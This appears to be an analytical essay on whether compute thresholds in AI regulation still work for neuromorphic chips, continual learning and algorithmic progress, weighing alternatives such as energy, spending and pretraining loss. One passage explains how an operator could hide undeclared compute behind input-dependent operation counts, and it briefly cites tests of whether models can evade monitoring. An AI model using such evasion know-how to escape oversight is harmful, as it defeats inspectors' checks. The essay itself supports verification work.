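Kashif and colleagues argue that three assumptions behind AI regulation fail for neuromorphic systems: that more operations mean more capability and risk, that auditors can inspect a model's weights, and that training ends before use begins. According to them, spiking chips do useful tasks with very few conventional operations, keep changing their own weights, and learn continuously from their surroundings.

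There is a good case that neuromorphic chips lack a clear unit of compute. Researchers have reported performance in synaptic operations per second, joules per inference and spikes per neuron, which reportedly made systematic comparison impossible. Export controls could miss these chips too. Even if all of Hala Point's advertised operations count, each of its chips has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 140, less than a tenth of the lowest export-control threshold.

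Although the unit is unclear, a regulator could still choose one type of discrete event that digital chips process and count it, so thresholds are not "inapplicable", as Kashif and colleagues call them. They also claim that spiking systems need very little computation. To support this for training, they would need to show a capable spiking model whose whole training, including that of any model it was built from, used far fewer operations than training a conventional equivalent. Their main numerical evidence, the NorthPole figures, covers only inference.

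The weights on digital neuromorphic chips can generally be read. SpiNNaker2 can store its weights in ordinary SRAM, and a program can request the contents of any memory address on any chip in the system. Loihi 2 also stores weights as digital numbers. Reading a whole machine is manageable because, at one byte per synapse, Hala Point's 128 billion synapses would take up 128 gigabytes, slightly less than a 70-billion-weight language model at two bytes per weight. Mixed-signal neuromorphic chips, which use some analog circuits, are harder to read.

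If a chip changes its weights as it runs, a single copy of the weights soon goes out of date. Inspectors could take copies at set times, much as a developer saves checkpoints. To rerun the computation between two copies, they would also need the membrane potentials, the spikes still in transit, the learning rule and the inputs.

The rerun might still not match. Scholze and colleagues warn that exact reproducibility isn't guaranteed on SpiNNaker2, because heavily loaded cores may fall behind the others. Longer time steps should help by giving every core time to finish. Loihi 2's cores wait for one another, and the chip uses whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of additions doesn't affect the total unless a number overflows. Exact replay therefore seems plausible on Loihi 2, but inspectors would have to test it.

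### When does a learning system finish training?

The argument about continuous learning is stronger. Some neuromorphic chips can adjust a connection based on the timing of the spikes on either side of it, without a backward pass through the whole network. A system could keep learning this way while it answers questions or steers a robot, so its training might have no end date.

Suppose a developer trains the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example, using 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and releases it with learning switched on. If learning takes as many operations per token as ordinary training, each token adds 2.4 × 10^12 operations. At 100 billion tokens a day, the total passes 10^26 after about 267 days. The California and New York laws count compute used in later modifications, so the model might become a frontier model at that point.

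The answer would change if the developer ran 1,000 copies that each learned only from its own users. Each copy would add a thousandth as many operations, and none would come near the threshold in that time. If the developer regularly merged what the copies had learned, it would make more sense to add up their operations. A regulator would have to decide when to count separate copies as one model.

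A workable rule might require a running total and a new report whenever that total crosses a set amount. Kashif and colleagues also suggest monitoring how many weights change, which would show whether learning was active.

None of this is unique to neuromorphic hardware. A developer could create the same problem by updating a model every night on GPUs. Conversely, the main SpiNNaker2 software for spiking networks keeps the networks' weights fixed. In 2024, Intel presented continuously learning language models as a future possibility. Regulators should therefore ask whether learning is switched on, whatever chip the model runs on.

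### Power readings and event counters

Kashif and colleagues write that a neuromorphic processor's energy use is proportional to the number of meaningful events. If that were exactly true, a power meter would make a good event counter. But Scholze and colleagues measured a looser relationship in SpiNNaker2. At its lower voltage, the chip used 235 milliwatts with its processors asleep, more than half the 425 milliwatts it used with all of them running a standard test program.

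The chip's settings matter as well. Scholze and colleagues ran a network that recognises hand gestures at three settings, with the same accuracy each time:

| Setting | Time step | Energy | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 ms | 2.01 J | 0.67 W |
| Fast | 1 ms | 1.02 J | 1.02 W |
| Automatic switching | 1 ms | 0.74 J | 0.74 W |

The slow setting drew the least power but used the most energy, because the job took three times as long. In the automatic setting, each core switched to the fast speed only when enough spikes arrived, so the input affected power through both the number of spikes and the speed of the cores.

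Energy per operation can vary even more on Loihi 2. Abreu and colleagues estimate that a language model with 370 million weights would use 405 millijoules per token when writing text but only 3.7 when reading a long prompt, though it performs roughly the same number of operations per token in both cases. The chip can process many prompt tokens in parallel, but when writing, it has to finish each token before starting the next. An inspector who applied the reading figure to electricity used for writing would overstate the amount of computation by a factor of about 110.

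Because a neuromorphic chip's operation count varies with its input, a cheating operator can hide undeclared work. Suppose a declared job needs between 100 million and 200 million synaptic operations per second, depending on how busy the input is. If the operator feeds it quiet input, another 100 million operations per second could pass as part of the declared job. Inspectors could prevent most of this by replaying a sample of the inputs to find the true spiking rate.

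Event counters would give better evidence. SpiNNaker2 already has 16 configurable counters in the router that passes spikes between cores, and others on the links between chips. They have three weaknesses as a meter:

- They count packets, and one packet can reach a single neuron or thousands. In a fully connected layer, every neuron has the same number of outgoing connections, so inspectors could multiply the spikes from that layer by this number. In an irregular network, they would need to know which neurons had fired.
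- The matrix accelerators can work without sending any spikes. An operator could therefore run a conventional network that these counters barely registered.
- Software configures the counters, so they would need the same protection and signed totals as a GPU's.

A chipmaker could solve the packet problem by counting each time a core fetches a weight. This is harder on SpiNNaker2, where ordinary software adds the weights, so a meter would have to recognise particular instructions or memory accesses. With this counter, another on the matrix accelerators, and a record of the number format, inspectors could estimate operations without power measurements. They could still use those measurements to check for activity the counters missed.

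### Spiking language models

The largest documented spiking language models were trained on GPUs. Pan and colleagues made SpikingBrain-76B by converting Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional model already trained on 18 trillion tokens. They copied parts of it to make a mixture-of-experts model with 76 billion weights, about 12 billion of which process each token. They then trained it on roughly 160 billion more tokens, using hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

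During this kind of training, the software replaces a series of spikes with a single whole number, so all the time steps collapse into one pass and the ordinary architecture method works. Suitable hardware can expand the number into spikes later, when the model runs. Pan and colleagues' main test scores come from versions that still used floating-point numbers, so the scores show that the conversion to a new architecture worked but don't measure how well the model performs with spikes.

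In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used Nvidia A100s to convert a smaller Qwen model into one with 5 billion weights. In their spike coding, 64% of possible spikes were absent. They report that, in simulation, a neuromorphic design used 46.5% to 48.1% less power than an ordinary 8-bit design, depending on clock speed.

It is also possible to train a spiking model from scratch. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronSpark*, trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on 2.1 billion tokens, starting from random weights. The usual formula gives these approximate totals:

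| Training | Weights used per token | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before conversion | 7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.6 × 10^23 |
| Further training of SpikingBrain-76B | 12 billion | 160 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Main further training of SpikingBrain2.0 | 5 billion | 14 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 |
| NeuronSpark | 1.1 billion | 2.1 billion | 1.4 × 10^19 |

The SpikingBrain2.0 figure is probably too low. Its language model took about 4,656 A100-hours, enough for 5.2 × 10^21 operations at the chips' peak speed. The formula leaves out the extra compute for very long inputs, the later fine-tuning, and the compute used to run the original model to teach the new one.

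Training SpikingBrain-76B and its base model took about 7.7 × 10^23 operations in total, a thirteenth of the EU threshold. More than 98% of that was conventional training, done before the base model was converted into a spiking model. A regulator who counted only the conversion would miss nearly all the computation.

Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026) used a stricter form of spiking in *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, letting each neuron fire at most once in a set period, and built models with up to 1.5 billion weights. These models did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of understanding and common sense, but were clearly worse at predicting text. The researchers estimated energy use from spike counts rather than measuring it on a neuromorphic chip. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) proposes another design, and notes that running a model with billions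 of weights on sparse additions alone is still difficult.

The models run on neuromorphic chips are smaller still or less well documented. Abreu and colleagues implemented one block of their 370-million-weight model on a single Loihi 2 chip and estimated the performance of the whole model. Darwin Monkey may run a larger model, but running a converted model doesn't show that the machine could train one.

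Frontier training in December 2026 uses far more compute. A run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would take about 130 times as much compute as all the training behind SpikingBrain-76B and 7 million times as much as NeuronSpark's.

Hala Point would need more than 800 years to perform even 10^25 synaptic operations at its peak rate. At the higher rate Intel gives for conventional networks, 10^25 operations would take 16 years. A model with 1.6 trillion weights, the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, would need at least 13 of these machines to give each weight its own synapse. A developer who wanted a frontier-scale spiking model would therefore almost certainly train it on GPUs or similar chips, whose operations existing methods can count.

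## Other units of account

People look for alternatives to operation counts for two reasons. New hardware makes operations harder to count, as with the spiking layer whose total could vary by a factor of 40. Algorithmic progress makes even a correct count less informative, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A unit that helps with one problem may not help with the other.

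### Two operation counts instead of one

The smallest change would be to keep counting operations but report two totals. One would be model operations, calculated from the network's design. The other would be the events the hardware counts, such as synaptic operations or one-bit additions, labelled as such. Regulators would compare only the model operations with a legal threshold, while inspectors would use the hardware total to account for a chip's time.

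*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that regulators can compare compute across different hardware because it doesn't depend on specific infrastructure. For ordinary neural networks, this is true of model operations but not of hardware operations. The number of hardware operations for the same model can differ nearly fiftyfold between a chip that multiplies in a single step and one that adds one bit at a time.

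*NeuroBench* (2023), a set of benchmarks for brain-inspired algorithms and chips, already counts operations in several ways. Its dense count includes every connection and neuron output, even zeros, so it measures the work for a chip that can't skip them. It counts a synaptic operation as a multiply-accumulate if the incoming signal can take many values, but as a simple accumulate if the signal is a spike, because a spike has the value 1 and multiplying by 1 takes no work.

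If one execution of the earlier spiking layer covers all four time steps, the dense count is 4 million synaptic operations and the spikes cause 200,000 accumulates. Requiring developers to publish both figures prevents them from reporting only the more favorable one.

An auditor can work out some of NeuroBench's measures from the model alone, such as how much memory it needs and how many connections are missing. But the auditor has to run the model on the benchmark data to count synaptic operations. The definitions also assume a digital chip that works in time steps, such as Loihi 2 or SpiNNaker2, so they don't suit an analog circuit that settles continuously.

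Even with two totals, the developer's records would still be the main evidence for how long training lasted. Two totals also don't help with a network that has no agreed dense equivalent.

### Timing chips on the same job

A regulator could instead run the same model on every chip and measure how many outputs each chip produces per second. If everyone agrees on the number of model operations per output, multiplying the two numbers gives the useful operations per second that inspectors need to account for chip-hours.

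Any laboratory that can obtain the chip could repeat the test. It would work for wafer-scale chips, in-memory processors and analog arrays if the rules set a minimum accuracy. They would need to do so because an analog chip can often run faster by being less precise.

However, a chip may do much better on the reference job than on anything else. Taalas's HC1 would get an extremely high score if the reference model were Llama 3.1 8B, and no score for any other model. An inference test is also a poor guide to training performance. A laboratory would understate the chip's speed if its programmers were less skilled than the operator's.

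The choice of task matters for neuromorphic chips too. Kashif and colleagues describe NeuroBench tasks that range from classifying handwritten digits to recognising gestures with cameras that record only changes in brightness. These are reasonable tests of small, low-power devices, but they don't measure how fast a chip could train a language model.

### Energy per output

Kashif and colleagues want regulators to require makers of "edge-class" chips, which are used in devices outside data centres, to publish the energy needed for one output on a standard benchmark. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 to classify a handwritten digit, and 10 to 30 millijoules, or 4,000 to 12,000 times as much, for GPUs achieving similar accuracy.

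A laboratory with a good power meter could check such a figure. Comparing any two chips this way is fair if they do the same task equally accurately and serve the same number of users at once. But the figure measures efficiency, so it can't be used to determine the size of a training run.

Suppose a developer trains two language models with the same design and 3 billion weights each. The first trains on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^22 operations. The second trains on 15 trillion, which takes 2.7 × 10^23. On the same chip, both models use the same energy to generate a token, although the second took 15 times as much computation to train.

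To estimate the size of a training run from energy, inspectors need to know the total energy it used. A benchmark can help only with the energy per operation, and even that varied 25-fold between jobs on one A100. A law could instead limit total training energy, whatever chips the developer used, but developers with more efficient chips could do more training within the limit.

### One comparison under three units

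IBM's test of a 3-billion-weight language model shows how much the choice of unit matters. The table compares one of the 16 NorthPole cards with one H100 serving 16 requests at a time. The throughput and energy figures come from the test, and the peak rates come from specifications.

| Unit | One NorthPole card | One H100 | Which comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 210 trillion | 1,979 trillion | H100, by 9.4 times |
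| Tokens generated per second | 1,772 | 3,347 | H100, by 1.9 times |
| Energy per generated token | 0.024 J | 0.21 J | NorthPole, by 8.8 times |

The ranking changes with the unit and with the test conditions, which were unequal. The NorthPole card generated more than four times as many tokens per second as an H100 serving only one request.

The card is also an odd unit because one NorthPole card can't hold the whole model. The 16-card server draws about as much power as one H100, and NorthPole leads in every row when those two are compared. A regulator would therefore have to specify the job, the number of users and the size of the system for the results to mean much.

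### Measuring how much a model is learning

Kashif and colleagues' other proposal is for chips that keep learning while people use them. Many neuromorphic chips can set a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule changes a weight. The chip would add up the flags over a set number of inferences and report the weight-change ratio:

weight-change ratio = weights modified in the window ÷ all weights

If learning modified 1.28 billion of Hala Point's 128 billion synapses in one window, the ratio would be 1%. A low, steady ratio suggests the model is mostly frozen. A sudden rise could mean it is adapting to new data or that someone has tampered with it. A regulator could then require the operator to restrict the model until someone had investigated. Inspectors wouldn't need to see the weights, but the chip would have to sign its reports so that the operator couldn't alter them.

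The ratio would work on any chip that can detect changes to its weights. On a GPU, inspectors could calculate something similar by comparing saved copies of the weights. But the ratio doesn't measure how large the changes were, or how many times each weight changed. Ordinary training adjusts nearly every weight at nearly every step, so a run of 100 steps and a run of a million would both have a ratio close to 100%.

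An operator could also avoid the flags by training a model elsewhere and loading the new weights onto the chip, so the chip would need to record weight loading as well as learning. On an analog chip, weights can also drift without a learning rule.

### A separate profile for each architecture

Analysts could also keep a profile for each kind of chip instead of looking for one unit. Each profile would record what limits the chip's performance and how quickly engineers are overcoming that limit.

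The case for using other units is that peak operations and memory bandwidth tracked AI computing fairly well only while almost everyone used GPUs or similar chips. Groq's chip has no HBM, so a chart of HBM bandwidth leaves it out. Peak rates also don't reflect improvements in how operators arrange their chips. For example, an operator might use one group of GPUs to process prompts and another to generate replies, so that each group can waste less of its capacity even though no chip's peak rate has changed.

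A profile of each chip would cover its architecture, design, manufacture and use in data centres. Cerebras may be limited by how many specially wired wafers TSMC can produce, Groq by the cost and density of SRAM, and GPU operators by utilisation. Analysts would model what happens when engineers remove each limit, rather than extend a trend line based on GPUs. They would also follow AI tools for chip design, which could make specialised chips much cheaper to develop.

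I find this convincing as a way to forecast computing power, because independent analysts could check many of the details against sales, factory capacity and published tests, and each chip would be compared with others like it. It is much weaker as a legal unit, because the profiles can't be added together. A developer who used 5,000 GPUs and 200 wafers would have two totals and no way to compare them with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

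A single number also shows who has what share of the world's computing power, which separate profiles would not. Epoch AI puts the global total at around 20 million H100-equivalents and estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the operational supply at the end of 2025. It thinks the five best-resourced developers together were probably using less than half.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a compromise in which AI companies would log their chip-hours by type of chip, convert them into a common unit, and publish the conversion ratios. They would disclose, perhaps every two weeks, how much computing went to serving customers, to research that makes models more capable, and to other uses, and an outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%.

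That would be difficult with very different chips. Suppose a company uses 50,000 H100s for research on more capable models and 3,000 WSE-3 wafers to serve customers. These are the results under three of the conversion ratios discussed earlier:

| Basis for the ratio | H100-equivalents per wafer | Share of computing used for research |
|---|---|---|
| Projected training throughput | 10 | 63% |
| Dense peak | 16 | 51% |
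| Advertised sparse peak | 63 | 21% |

The company could appear to cut its research by two-thirds without moving any jobs or falsifying any logs. Publishing the ratios would make this easier to notice, but having a regulator set them in advance would be safer.

### Spending

Every chip has a price, so money is one of the few units that cover GPUs, wafers and analog arrays. An accountant can check invoices, payroll and cloud bills without understanding the hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats the cost of compute as an advantage, because a high threshold mostly spares universities and small companies.

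The same training run can have very different costs. At 50% utilisation, 10^26 operations would take about 56 million H100-hours. The run would cost $112 million at $2 an hour and $56 million at $1. Only the first would have exceeded the $100 million threshold in New York's original bill. A developer that makes its own chips, or gets them at a discount from an investor, could report an even lower cost. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to include salaries, failed experiments and data.

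Anthropic put the training cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a 2025 post by the management professor Ethan Mollick (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic also said that the model had used less than 10^26 operations. The model would therefore have fallen below both a $100 million cost threshold and a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Weighted scores

Some critics of compute thresholds would combine many measures into one score. In *Beyond Compute*, Watson proposes rating each AI system on 13 factors, on a scale such as 0 to 10, then multiplying each rating by a weight and adding the results. Emergent capabilities and autonomy have the largest weights, at 11% each. Training compute has a weight of 7%, and so do unusual architectures and hardware such as photonic chips.

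A combined score can draw attention to a model even if its operation count is low or meaningless. But raising the training compute rating from 0 to 10 adds only 0.7 points to a total out of 10. Running a modest model on a photonic chip could add just as much without making the model more capable.

Different assessors could also reach quite different totals. Four factors (emergent capabilities, autonomy, value alignment and deceptiveness) together make up 38% of the score. If two assessors differed by two points on each of these, their totals would differ by 0.76 points, more than the entire contribution of training compute. It is also unclear whether a well-aligned model should get a low rating for alignment or a high one, which would make it look more dangerous. Watson doesn't test the score on real systems, so there is no evidence yet that the score would pick out the right ones.

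### When a correct count means less

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, fall below the state thresholds of 10^26 operations. Many took "considerably less", in Kaplan's words as quoted by backslashN. The problems with unusual chips don't explain this. Even if those counts are exactly right, a regulator relying on 10^26 would miss some of the most capable models in the world.

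*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden signed his executive order, would take about 5 × 10^24 operations in December 2026, which is below even the EU threshold.

Better data can have the same effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer model designs 3.7-fold. If the gains multiply, developers in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute they needed in 2019 for the same results. The figure may differ for frontier models, which use at least a million times more compute.

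Some people have proposed using "effective compute", which adjusts for changes in efficiency much as economists adjust prices for inflation. For example, a regulator might set a limit of 10^25 operations at 2023 levels of efficiency. But someone has to choose which test defines equal performance, and there is no agreed method. Patel and Han used ten relatively easy benchmarks, and harder ones might have given a different adjustment.

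### Measuring capability directly

The alternative is to measure the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Each company would agree not to go below certain levels of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who thinks this is much better than compute alone, because so much progress comes from using compute more efficiently. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

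Loss doesn't depend on the hardware used for training, and it can reveal changes that an operation count would miss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

Kaplan objects that loss ignores reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a capability index:

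| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher on capability tests. It might also push developers to do less pretraining and more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. Outsiders can't easily compare companies because each one measures loss on its own data, which in OpenAI's case is private code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that the capability tests used different settings, so small differences in scores may not mean much.

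Kaplan would instead combine a capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the public version of the index in the table, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Such tests are fair to models trained on any chip, but evaluators should run them on accurate digital hardware because a noisy analog chip could make the same model look much weaker, as happened with Llama 3 8B.

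Independent evaluators can check capability scores only if companies give them access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The tests are also becoming less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

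Capability tests also have a more basic limitation: they need a model to test. Before training, a developer can only forecast whether a law based on these tests will apply. An inspector looking for secret training in a data centre may not have a model to test.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds therefore usually defend them as a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that compute is an imprecise guide to risk, and that a small model trained on biological data could be dangerous. It argues that developers can estimate compute in advance, outsiders can verify it to some extent, and a high total usually means a costly and capable model. Regulators would then use evaluations to decide how much scrutiny the model needs.

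Anthropic's disclosure weakens this argument but does not defeat it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models. He said the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, even though it expects this to affect its own models more than most. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

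The law-journal article gives some support to a lower figure. It cites evidence that improvements after training can raise a model's capability as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30, and suggests leaving a safety margin. A regulator would need a threshold between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 to catch models that could become as capable as one trained with 10^26. Anthropic's proposed 10^25 is within that range.

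Lowering a threshold is fairly easy for a law that requires developers to report their models, since the main drawback is more paperwork and evaluations. It is harder for a treaty that relies on finding secret training. backslashN calls the Anthropic figures really bad news for such agreements. The forum user Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, and guesses that Anthropic's strongest models still exceed 10^26.

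A tenfold difference in training operations could determine whether inspectors find a site. At 50% utilisation, training with 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 23,000 H100s and at least 23 megawatts, and satellites should be able to detect a site that size. Training with 10^25 operations in the same time would take about 2,300 H100s and a little over 2 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which detection becomes reliable.
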